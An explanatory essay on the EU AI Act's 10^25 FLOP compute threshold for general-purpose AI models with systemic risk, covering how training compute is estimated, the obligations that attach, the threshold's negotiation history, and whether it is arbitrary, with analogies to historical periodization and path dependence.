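# The EU AI Act's compute threshold: does an arbitrary legal number outlast its reasons?

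## What is the EU compute threshold, and what happens when a model crosses it?

The EU compute threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that computers perform while training an AI model. It is set in the Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Union's general law on AI, which entered into force in August 2024. When a model's training exceeds the threshold, the Act presumes that the model is among the most advanced in existence. Its provider then has additional duties to test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

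The threshold applies only to general-purpose AI models. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, defines these as models that show "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many kinds of product. Large language models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini are familiar examples. A provider is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. All providers must have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training data, and most must also keep technical documentation. Providers whose models cross the threshold have additional duties.

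### Counting the arithmetic

A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation, a string of digits plus an exponent that sets where the point goes. Adding or multiplying two such numbers is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. Chip makers use almost the same abbreviation for operations per second, a measure of speed, which causes confusion. The EU threshold is a total number of operations, regardless of how fast they are performed.

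A language model consists mostly of adjustable numbers called parameters, and it can have hundreds of billions of them. To train it, a developer feeds it text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), has it predict the next token, and adjusts the parameters to reduce its prediction errors. The model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in this process.

Nobody tallies the operations one at a time. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate the total. The first starts from the design of the model:

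C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, happen when the model makes its prediction. About four more happen when the training program runs backward through the network to find how much each parameter contributed to the error. In mixture-of-experts models, only part of the network handles each token, so P counts only the active parameters.

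Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, makes a convenient example because Meta published both inputs. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

A detailed count of the operations comes to 4.06 × 10^25, about 7% more than the shortcut gives. The shortcut leaves out the computation that grows with the length of text the model takes in at once, so it should come out a little low. On either figure, Llama 3.1 405B is at roughly four times the threshold.

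The second method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip, and U the utilisation, or the share of that peak the chips actually reached. One of the Commission's worked examples is a small language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. With a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the product is roughly 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the same assumptions, a single H100 would need about 640 years to reach the threshold of 10^25 operations, and ten thousand would need a little over three weeks.

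The two methods can differ by up to a factor of two. Utilisation is the obvious source of error. If the chips in the Commission's example had averaged 25% of their peak, the true figure would be half the one given. This hardly matters for a model like Llama 3.1 405B, because every plausible estimate puts it on the same side of the threshold, but it matters a lot for a model close to 10^25. The Commission lets providers use any method, provided that the result is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A provider could therefore report 8 × 10^24 in good faith for a model whose true total was slightly above 10^25. Two estimates for one model that differ by a factor of two cannot both be that accurate, and the provider initially decides which to believe.

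The threshold applies to the "cumulative" amount of computation. Under *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, this covers everything meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. If a developer generates 100 private samples with an AI model and keeps the best ten for training, the Commission counts the computation used to generate all 100. It does not count safety testing or failed experiments that only teach the engineers something.

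The most consequential exclusion concerns distillation, the practice of training a small model to imitate a large one. The small model's developer can leave the compute used to train the large model out of the official total. Two models with similar abilities can therefore have very different totals if only one of them was distilled.

### From a count to a legal status

The Act calls models in the stricter tier "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Their defining feature is "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A systemic risk is a risk specific to those capabilities that has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread at scale through the chain of companies building on the model. The effect may come from the model's reach or from foreseeable harm to things like public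 health, security or fundamental rights.

These definitions compare a model with the most advanced ones instead of setting a fixed level of ability, so the Commission expects the bar for high-impact capabilities to rise as models improve. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object to the whole approach. They argue that ordinary models can cause large-scale manipulation or discrimination, and that a modest system embedded in critical infrastructure may matter more than a huge one that few people use. This is a fair criticism of the law's idea of systemic risk, but it would apply to any threshold meant to find the most advanced models, whatever the number.

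*Article 51* provides two routes into the tier. A model qualifies under paragraph 1(a) if suitable technical tools, benchmarks and indicators show that it has high-impact capabilities, or under paragraph 1(b) if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The compute threshold, in paragraph 2, applies to the first route. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP.

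The threshold measures risk only indirectly, through one inference from compute to capability and a second, supplied by the definitions, from capability to risk. The drafters had a practical reason to start with compute. They noted in Recital 111 that people may understand a model's full capabilities better once it is on the market, but the law requires precautions before then. The compute figure is available much earlier. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service, add that outsiders can check compute and that it tracks cost, so a threshold applies mainly to wealthy companies. They also concede that the link between compute and capability is imperfect.

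In principle, a model below 10^25 could fall under paragraph 1(a) if it were capable enough. But unless further rules add others, the Commission's guidelines recognise only two triggers for the duty to notify: crossing 10^25 and modifying an existing systemic-risk model heavily enough. Without a decision by the Commission, the threshold therefore almost entirely determines which models are classified as systemic-risk.

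Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or it becomes known that the model will meet it. Because large training runs take months of planning and companies have to reserve chips in advance, the Commission expects providers to estimate the total compute before the main training run begins, and to notify it then if the estimate is above the threshold. The notification gives the figure to two significant digits (such as 2.3 × 10^25) and explains how the provider arrived at it. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep tracking compute, because later fine-tuning adds to the same total.

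The presumption is rebuttable. A provider may submit, together with its notification, "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. The most natural argument is that the model is not capable enough. The relative definition helps the provider here, because it compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification. Benchmark results, actual or forecast, are the obvious evidence. The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so a provider presumably has an easier case for a model just over the threshold than for one at ten times that level.

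The provider still has a hard case to make. It bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must call the presumption "manifestly" into question. It cannot argue that its safety measures have made the model harmless, because the Commission treats those measures as part of what the stricter tier requires. The duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition. They continue while the Commission considers the arguments, and remain if it rejects them. If it accepts them, the duties end on the day the provider hears of the decision, but they can return if the facts change or turn out to have been wrong.

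If the Commission learns of a model that presents systemic risks and that a company hasn't reported, Article 52 allows it to designate the model anyway, and the company can be fined for failing to notify. The Commission must also publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

### Models below the number

The Commission can also designate models that never come near 10^25, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of experts that advises it. It has to weigh the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include compute, the number of parameters, and the size or quality of the training data. Others are closer to what people worry about: the model's performance on evaluations, its autonomy, the tools it can use, and the kinds of input and output it handles. The last two criteria concern reach. They are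 the number of registered end-users and the model's impact on the EU market, which the law presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only with new reasons.

The hardest test of this power so far is ESM3, a family of protein-design models from the company EvolutionaryScale that produces no human language. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) asked whether the Act covers it. They divided a biological attack into seven steps and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective and not based on measurements,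 and other researchers doubt that today's biological tools add much real-world risk. Still, the question is reasonable because anyone can download the smallest version of ESM3.

ESM3's training compute is well below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Qureshi and colleagues report 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP and 771 billion training tokens for the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. These figures are inconsistent, because the 6 × P × D formula gives about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the reported amount. The larger figure probably belongs to the biggest version, which has 98 billion parameters. Both compute figures are below the threshold, so no presumption arises and only designation could bring ESM3 into the stricter tier.

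The Commission can designate only general-purpose models, and ESM3 probably doesn't qualify as one because it generates proteins. Under the Commission's guidelines, a general-purpose model is one that took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines also list models trained specifically to simulate "physical systems" among the examples that fall outside the Act. Annex XIII includes "biological sequences" as a type of input or output to consider, but it applies only to models that are already general-purpose.

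Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. But they argue that because the guidelines are not binding and allow for exceptional cases, the Commission could read "significant generality" broadly enough to include a model that performs many different tasks within biology, and then designate it under Article 51(1)(b). This seems right as a reading of the text, though the Commission would have to depart from its own published examples. The power to designate exists to make up for the crudeness of the compute threshold, and it can do that for a chatbot trained on unusually little compute. It is much less useful for a specialised model, however dangerous, because the obstacle is the definition of "general-purpose", which would remain even if the 10^25 threshold changed.

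### The duties, and since when

However a model enters the tier, its provider owes the four duties in *Article 55*:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from developing the model, from selling it or from its use;
- track and document serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
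- keep the model and the hardware it runs on secure.

The Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its main training run through every later update by its provider, and expects risk assessment to continue throughout, not only at release. Providers can show compliance by following a code of practice that the Commission has assessed as adequate, or they can make their own case that other measures are sufficient. The Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines explains that free and open-source models are exempt from some of the ordinary paperwork, but lose that exemption once they count as systemic-risk models.

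These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, as have the two-week notification rule and the Commission's power to rule on rebuttals and to designate models. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce any of these rules until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. It can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing a request for information is enough for a fine, as Stan noted in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). A 2026 amendment to the Act postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, but these are a separate category. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service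 updated in October 2026, still shows both August dates for general-purpose models.

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, an answer on its help site, the Commission calls technical talks with providers its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. It adds that most of the relevant companies have signed the code of practice. The Commission does not present August 2026 as a sharp change, but a provider whose model crosses 10^25 now risks formal enforcement, which it did not when legislators set the number.

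Lawmakers called 10^25 operations an "initial threshold", and the Commission has the power to amend it. But a fixed number has to identify the most advanced models even as the field advances, and people can keep using a convenient dividing line long after the reasons for it have weakened, as historians do with "the Middle Ages". Does 10^25 still identify the models it was meant to find, or is it becoming a line that people keep for convenience?

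## Where did 10^25 come from, and was it arbitrary?

The compute threshold was a late addition to the AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 proposal focused mainly on how people would use AI systems, and required little of the companies that made the underlying models. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and left the details for general-purpose AI to later legislation. In June 2023, the Parliament proposed duties for every "foundation model", meaning a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. Neither the Council nor the Parliament sorted models by training compute in these positions.

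*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis written soon after the Act was agreed, reports that negotiators debated compute thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP in the trilogues, the closed talks in which Parliament, Council and Commission agree on a final text. The top of that range is 100,000 times the bottom. Even 10^23, which the Commission now uses as a rough minimum for calling a model general-purpose, is a hundred times the lowest figure. The people proposing these numbers almost certainly didn't all have the same models in mind.

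The same analysis traces the idea of regulating by compute to the "Center for AI Governance", apparently the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford. It also points to a prominent July 2023 paper that gave 10^26 FLOP as an example of a simple cutoff for models that might have dangerous capabilities. A US executive order adopted 10^26 for its reporting rules in October 2023, so the figure already had some authority by November.

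### From 10^26 to 10^25

In November the talks nearly collapsed over whether to regulate these models at all. Germany, France and Italy, under pressure from their own AI companies, wanted self-regulation through a code of conduct, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). The Commission proposed a compromise that kept stricter rules for the most powerful models but weakened the regulation overall. Spain, which then chaired the Council, still lacked the three governments' support for its approach when ambassadors were due to discuss it on 1 December, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*.

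The draft for that discussion is in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note dated 28 November. Much of it is close to the final law, including the definition of high-impact capabilities and the presumption based on training compute. But the threshold is written as "10~26", evidently a typo for 10^26.

By 7 December the threshold was ten times lower. The news site Euractiv had seen a compromise document from the final round of talks that set it at 10^25, according to Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023). The negotiators reached political agreement the next day. It is not clear from the Council's note, the leak or what the Commission told journalists afterwards who lowered the figure or what argument they made.

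Another change between the drafts may help explain the cut. The November draft had two automatic triggers. A model would enter the stricter tier if it passed 10^26 FLOP, or if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. A widely sold model such as GPT-4 could therefore have qualified on its number of business users, whatever its training compute. The December compromise made that number one of several criteria the AI Office would weigh when designating models case by case. Compute was then the only automatic trigger, and at 10^26 it would probably have caught no model on the market. Lowering it to 10^25 would have restored some immediate effect. This explanation is an inference from the order of the drafts, and this report cites no negotiator who confirms it.

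The Commission gave its own explanation of the figure at a press briefing on 11 December, which TechCrunch covered in *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*. An official said the figure was meant to capture the current generation of frontier models, but the Commission also said lawmakers had not discussed whether it would apply to GPT-4 or Google's Gemini. The official said that no official source gave these models' compute and that companies would have to assess their own, but added that the scientific literature associated figures of this size with the most modern models. Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act* complained that it was "completely unclear" whom the stricter rules were for.

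It is hard to set a threshold at the frontier without some idea of which models are there. Perhaps the official was only avoiding classifying named companies' products in public. Outsiders did have a fairly definite list. The law professor Philipp Hacker wrote in his *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, dated 10 December 2023, that to his knowledge only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and perhaps one or two other models were above 10^25.

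Even GPT-4's place on that list rested on estimates, because OpenAI had not published its training compute. Outside estimates put it near 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the hardware formula from the previous section shows how one can arrive there. Erben and colleagues cite a report that the training took about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, each with a peak of 312 trillion operations per second. If those chips ran for three months at a third of their peak, the total is:

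25,000 × (7.8 × 10^6 seconds) × (3.12 × 10^14) × 0.33 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

The duration and utilisation are assumptions. Erben and colleagues say that large training runs usually last two to four months, at 20% to 60% utilisation. Those ranges give estimates from about 8 × 10^24 to about 5 × 10^25, so GPT-4 was probably above the threshold, but nobody outside OpenAI could be sure from the hardware alone.

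Later official sources add little about why the negotiators chose this value. Recital 111 states that an "initial threshold" should be set and regularly adjusted, but it does not defend a particular figure. The European Commission's 2025 Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models and notes that a training run of this size costs tens of millions of euros. Erben and colleagues, who worked with the AI Office on their study, wrote that 10^25 was "likely established to capture" models matching the most advanced ones at the time of drafting. They presumably wrote "likely" because they had no documented calculation to cite.

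### Three meanings of "arbitrary"

A legal number may be called arbitrary for three reasons. There may have been no good reason to draw a line at all, there may have been no reason to draw it at this exact point rather than nearby, or the number may have had a reason once and since lost it. Only the third would make 10^25 resemble an outdated period label, and whether it applies depends on what has happened to AI since 2023. By April 2026 the journalist Luca Bertuzzi was already calling the threshold outdated, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The first two concern the original decision, and the drafting history bears most directly on the second.

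There was certainly a range of defensible choices. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, divided it into three bands as things stood in mid-2024:

- Models between 10^26 and 10^27 would be larger than any yet released. A line here concentrates on the systems whose abilities are hardest to predict, but may miss dangerous models that already exist.
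- Models between 10^25 and 10^26 were at the frontier. Some already showed possible warning signs of dangerous abilities, and a government might want to check the developers' assurances for itself.
- Models between 10^24 and 10^25 were somewhat behind. Including them gives a wide safety margin, at the price of regulating many models that later prove harmless.

Each band had advocates, and the Spanish presidency's draft used the first. Hacker wanted the threshold set at 10^24 because he thought GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard, then ordinary commercial models, already showed systemic risks. He cited an estimate that compliance would add only about 1% to the development cost of models that size. Before the law was published, he was already urging the Commission to lower the threshold by delegated act.

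The Act's own definitions give a reason for choosing the middle band, around 10^25. They concern models that match or exceed the most advanced ones on record, so a threshold above every existing model would have excluded even the models that set that standard. As late as July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of no model officially reported above 10^26. They counted one officially reported above 10^25, Inflection AI's Inflection-2, and a few others that outsiders estimated to be above it, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

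There was no reason for setting the threshold at exactly 10^25 floating-point operations, or at least none that anyone has published. Nothing special happens inside a neural network when its training compute passes a power of ten, and the negotiators could have defended 7 × 10^24 or 1.5 × 10^25 with the same arguments. The round figure suggests that they were choosing among orders of magnitude and did not try to be more exact.

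Rounding to the nearest power of ten can move a threshold by a factor of up to 3.2. The compute of the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, so that error equals up to ten months of growth. The November and December drafts differed by a whole power of ten, which equals about twenty months. These are long periods in AI, and the difference matters to a company whose model falls between the candidate thresholds. But a threshold with two significant digits would have looked more scientific without having a better basis, since plausible assumptions put GPT-4's training compute anywhere from 8 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^25.

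So the exact point is arbitrary, as most numerical rules are, but it was not neutral. A threshold of 10^24 would have covered several more commercial models. As far as Hacker knew at the time, 10^25 left the European developers Mistral and Aleph Alpha with only the basic duties. The Commission official denied that anyone had written the rules with particular companies in mind. But given what Germany, France and Italy had been demanding a few weeks earlier, at least some negotiators probably noticed the effect on European developers.

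### Why have a line at all?

Instead of a number, the law could have used a standard, telling providers of "highly capable" models to take extra care and letting regulators decide case by case which models those were. Heim and Koessler give the example of the EU's data protection law, which requires an impact assessment for certain processing of personal data "on a large scale" and leaves the concrete figure to the member states, which have chosen different ones. A company planning a training run months ahead would have trouble applying such a phrase, and the regulator would have trouble proving a breach.

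A number is more predictable, but it has to measure something suitable. Heim and Koessler, both then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue that training compute is the best quantity available because it is a single figure, easy to calculate and known before a model is released. It is also hard to game. A developer might get under a benchmark limit by lowering the model's score on that test without making the model much less useful. But cutting training compute while using the same methods produces a worse model, which is generally less dangerous. The Commission's later exclusion for distilled models weakens this point somewhat.

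Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk, but each of these relationships is loose. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on a few tasks, some abilities seem to appear suddenly, and the harm a model can do depends heavily on who uses it and how well society can defend itself.

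They conclude that a compute threshold should serve only as an initial filter. A crude measure is acceptable when the consequences of crossing the threshold are fairly cheap and easy to undo, such as notifying a regulator and testing the model. The test results should then determine which costly safeguards the developer needs. On this view, including some safe models does little harm, because they can be removed after a closer look.

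Heim and Koessler thought that the AI Act mostly used its number this way. Notification, evaluation and incident reports suit a filter, and they hoped that codes of practice would adjust the heavier duties of risk reduction and security to what the evaluations found. They also relied on the provider's right to show that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. The Commission has since set a high bar for showing this, as the previous section described. The position of the threshold matters more when it is harder to leave the stricter tier, so the bright-line argument is a little weaker for the Act as the Commission now applies it than for the Act they read in 2024.

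Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, objects to sorting models into those that have systemic risk and those that do not. Carey argues that legislators added systemic risk to the Act late and in haste, and that the two-way split abandons the proportionality a risk-based law is supposed to provide. The classification does lack proportionality, since a model at 1.1 × 10^25 is presumed to belong with one fifty times larger rather than with one at 9 × 10^24. But any rule with a threshold separates some similar cases, and the Act reduces the problem by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold. A sliding scale of duties would avoid the jump, but it would bring back much of the uncertainty that a fixed number is supposed to remove.

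Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab Cohere For AI, made a broader case against compute thresholds in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, and that regulators who rely on a threshold overestimate how well anyone can predict what a model can do from its size. She also argued that thresholds fixed in law would soon become obsolete.

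Evidence for this already existed when the negotiators chose 10^25. As *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* noted when discussing the new rules, developers had been enlarging their models without adding training data to match, and smaller models with more and better data were beginning to outperform bigger ones. It predicted that a compute threshold would "decay over time". Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that techniques applied after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. At the top of that range, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like an unenhanced one trained with 2 × 10^25.

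Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker raised relevant problems but oversimplified what thresholds are for and described the laws that use them inaccurately. Their stronger argument is that developers can apply the enhancements to large models as well as small ones, and that some work better on large models. A small model may therefore overtake last year's large one and still trail this year's. If so, compute remains a reasonable guide to which models are most capable at any given time, even as it becomes a poor guide to what a model of a given size can do.

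On that reading, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Hooker's argument is strong against a number that is meant to mark where danger begins and stays fixed for years, but much weaker against one that only sorts the leading models from the rest, provided that someone keeps updating it. Both arguments date from 2024, when developers were only beginning to release "reasoning" models, which do much more computation while answering. By 2025 Heim, writing with Erben and others, accepted that the link between pre-training compute and capability had weakened.

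### Two purposes for one number

A threshold could be meant to identify the most advanced models of the day, whatever they can do. Or it could mark a fixed level of capability, such as being able to give real help to someone building a biological weapon, whether or not better models exist.

In December 2023, one threshold could both pick out the leading models and mark a level of capability. The few models thought to be above 10^25 were the most advanced in the world and the first to reach their level of capability, so the negotiators did not have to choose between the two purposes. The threshold could not serve both for long. It has to rise with the largest training runs to keep picking out the leaders, but it has to fall to keep marking the same capability, because better methods let developers reach that capability with less compute.

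If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year and the compute needed for a given capability halves each year (the second rate is only for illustration), a threshold set at 10^25 should rise to 1.6 × 10^26 after two years to keep tracking the largest runs, but fall to 2.5 × 10^24 to keep tracking the same capability. Those two values differ by a factor of 64, and a threshold left at 10^25 would be wrong for both purposes.

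The text of the Act seems to refer to the most advanced models at any given time. Heim and Koessler point out that if legislators had meant the most advanced models as of a particular date, they would have named the date for legal certainty. The Commission reads the Act the same way. Its 2025 questions and answers describe updates as a way to keep the threshold on the leading models as AI advances.

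But the other purpose, covering every model with a given level of capability, has persisted. The November draft already named algorithmic improvements as a reason to update the number, as the final Act does, and the most obvious response to better algorithms is to lower it. Hacker argued for 10^24 because of what GPT-3.5 and its rivals could already do, and that argument did not depend on GPT-4. At the December briefing, the official said that the threshold might go up or down. In 2025, Erben and colleagues still listed as unsettled whether the main goal was to learn what is "coming down the pipeline" or to cover every model at a particular level of capability.

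People disagree about where the danger lies. Raising the threshold with the frontier makes sense if the worry is mostly about the unknown, since nobody has had time to study the newest models and society may learn to cope with the older ones. It makes less sense if the worry is about particular abilities. A model that can help with a biological attack remains just as able to do so after a stronger one comes out, and by then more people can afford to build its equal.

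## Why do period labels and legal numbers outlive their reasons?

The 10^25 FLOP threshold may stay in place even if it can no longer serve both of its purposes. People keep using many dividing lines after they have given up the original reasons for them. "The Middle Ages" is probably the best-known example, and historians' long debate about it shows how this happens.

### How the Middle Ages kept their name

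The name began as an insult. In the 1330s the Italian poet Petrarch contrasted the brilliance of ancient Rome with the darkness of the centuries since, including his own. About a century later the Florentine historian Leonardo Bruni divided history into three periods. Humanists, the scholars who led the revival of ancient learning, could then treat the middle period as a long gap between antiquity and themselves.

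The scheme reached textbooks in the late seventeenth century. Christoph Cellarius, a German professor who wrote compact histories for students, gave antiquity, the Middle Ages and the modern era a volume each. The middle volume, published in 1688, ran from the emperor Constantine to the Ottoman capture of Constantinople in 1453. In *Periodization and Globalization*, the conclusion to his book *Must We Divide History into Periods?*, the French medievalist Le Goff dates broad agreement among historians on the scheme to the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when history stopped being a purely literary genre and became something to teach the young.

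Few historians now accept the humanists' judgement. Medieval scholars knew ancient literature well, wrote in Latin and prized reason, even in theology. *Pieces of History* (Savy, 2014), a review of Le Goff's book, repeats his best example of how the label misleads. The great witch hunt ran from about 1560 to 1630, after every usual end date for the Middle Ages, yet many people think of witch-hunting as medieval.

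Le Goff's own remedy was a "long Middle Ages" in which the Renaissance was only a late phase. He argued that the rural economy and monarchies of medieval Europe lasted until the Industrial and French Revolutions. Savy finds this persuasive but also gives the opposing case that, by the sixteenth century, feudalism was losing ground to the state, the Reformation had split Christianity, and the West was turning from the Mediterranean to the Atlantic. In *La periodización en la historia y una larga Edad Media*, Astarita (2016) is harsher, calling Le Goff's argument weak and its treatment of other historians superficial. Le Goff thought the end date was wrong by about 250 years but still kept the name, even though, as Savy notes, calling the period "long" makes "middle" meaningless.

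The name "Middle Ages" has lasted longer than its dates. French universities conventionally start the period in 476, with the fall of the Western Roman Empire, and end it in 1492, with Columbus's voyage, but Cellarius used neither date. A category can therefore stay in use for centuries while people move its boundaries. In the AI Act, "systemic risk" is closest to the category name and the 10^25 threshold is more like a boundary date, so the changes in the dates are the more relevant comparison for the threshold.

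A boundary can still become hard to move once an institution organises itself around it. Fulton (2015), reviewing the English edition of Le Goff's book in *Must We Divide History Into Periods?, by Jacques Le Goff*, recalls a department that barred its medievalists from teaching any text written after 1550. They could teach Thomas Wyatt but not Spenser or Shakespeare. A lecturer who thought nothing special happened to English literature in 1550 would still have had to obey the rule. Changing it would have meant redistributing courses among colleagues, which is much more unpleasant than revising a theory.

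In *Periodization*, a defence of the practice, Woolf writes that period labels tend to "self-reify", meaning that people start to treat a span of dates as a real thing with its own character. Historians also often repair a bad boundary by adding a period. For example, German historians who found the break between antiquity and the Middle Ages too sharp placed a new period, late antiquity, across it and kept the two older ones.

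Woolf and Le Goff both think historians need periods of some kind, because nobody can explain change without dividing up the past. This is a good argument for having boundaries, but it doesn't justify any particular one, and the same is true of arguments for having legal thresholds.

### A boundary that geologists refused to draw

No authority decides when the Middle Ages ended, but geologists have one that sets the boundaries of their periods. In 2024 it ruled on a proposal to recognize the Anthropocene, an epoch defined by human impact on the planet. Approval would have ended the current epoch, the Holocene, which began 11,700 years ago. The proposal used a layer of sediment near the bottom of a Canadian lake as its reference point.

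The proposal went to a vote in an 18-member subcommission of the International Commission on Stratigraphy, which maintains the official geologic time scale. Approval required 60% of the vote. Twelve members voted against, four voted in favour and two abstained, according to the Institut Botànic de Barcelona (2024). The proposal would also have lost under a simple majority rule.

Some supporters disputed the result. The University of Vienna's *Statement on the IUGS Anthropocene Decision* reports that members of the working group behind the proposal complained of procedural irregularities and a lack of scientific counter-arguments. Eos, an earth science magazine, describes a heated argument over whether the subcommission had followed its statutes. The parent body, the International Union of Geological Sciences (IUGS, 2024), upheld the vote on 20 March but said that people would continue to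 use the term anyway.

An authority of this kind controls little beyond the official list. It could refuse to create an epoch, but it could not stop historians, journalists and other scientists from writing about the Anthropocene. Similarly, the European Commission can change the legal effect of 10^25 under the AI Act, but it cannot control how other people use the number.

### What holds a legal number in place

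Political scientists usually explain the persistence of rules by path dependence, the idea that earlier choices make some later ones more likely. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, uses the term narrowly, for processes in which each step along a path makes the next step in the same direction more attractive, and so makes the path harder to leave. Economists call this increasing returns.

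He illustrates it with an urn containing one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. If the first draw is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and after a second red it is 3/4. If the urn later holds 600 red balls and 400 black ones, adding another red ball raises the red share only from 60% to 60.04%. The share settles at a level that depends largely on chance in the first few draws.

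Rules can behave like this under four conditions, which Pierson takes from the economist Brian Arthur's work on technology. Setting up the arrangement is expensive, people get better at using it with practice, it is more useful when others use it too, and people choose it because they expect others to. The standard railway gauge, for example, has survived from the early nineteenth century, though no equipment from that time still runs. *Path Dependence*, an economic history article, attributes this partly to the need for each new part to fit the old ones, since railways almost never replace all their track and rolling stock at once.

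The compute threshold only partly fits this account. Providers have had to learn to count FLOP, keep records and forecast the total for a training run, and the Commission has had to write rules for doing so. Almost none of that work depends on the value 10^25, since a company that can tell whether it has crossed 10^25 can also tell whether it has crossed 10^26. Increasing returns therefore make it much harder to replace compute with another measure, such as benchmark scores, than to change the number.

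Hathaway argues in *Path Dependence in the Law* that precedent makes common-law systems path dependent, because each decision makes a similar one more likely. Suppose two readings of a contract clause are equally good and the first court happens to choose one. Later courts give that decision weight, companies draft their contracts around it, and after twenty years the other reading looks odd. Hathaway concludes that courts should consider relaxing the duty to follow precedent where path dependence is especially harmful.

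*The Path Dependence of the Law* adds that precedent may also discourage judges from noticing that conditions have changed, because they have less to justify when a case looks familiar. The 10^25 figure is in legislation, and precedent doesn't bind the people who can amend it. But officials can also overlook changed conditions, because a list of models above the threshold gives them an easy way to decide which ones deserve attention and less reason to ask whether it is still the right list.

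#### Round numbers and the lack of anywhere else to stop

The economist Thomas Schelling asked students where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if neither could contact the other. Many chose noon at the clock in Grand Central Station, as the American Economic Association recounts. Noon at Grand Central is a focal point, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it, even though it is no better than 12:20 at the public library.

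In *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), Schelling (1980) argued that focal points settle negotiations even when people can talk freely. Each side would usually concede a little more to avoid losing the deal, and each knows this about the other, so almost any position looks like one a party might retreat from. A conspicuous number gives both sides a place to stop. Someone who retreats from 60% to 50% can hold firm there, but at 49% the other side will expect the retreat to continue. Schelling's car salesman who calculates a rock-bottom price of $2,507.63 is "fairly pleading to be relieved of $7.63", which would bring the price to a round $2,500. After long talks over complicated formulas, countries funding a relief agency in the 1940s agreed to contribute 1% of gross national product each.

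This probably explains much of the choice of 10^25. The range that negotiators reportedly discussed contains only six whole powers of ten, and the drafts moved from one to the next. Schelling also points out that what looks obvious depends on how people frame the problem. Scientific notation makes powers of ten stand out. If the negotiators had set a threshold in euros of training cost, they might have chosen €50 million or €100 million and covered quite a different set of models.

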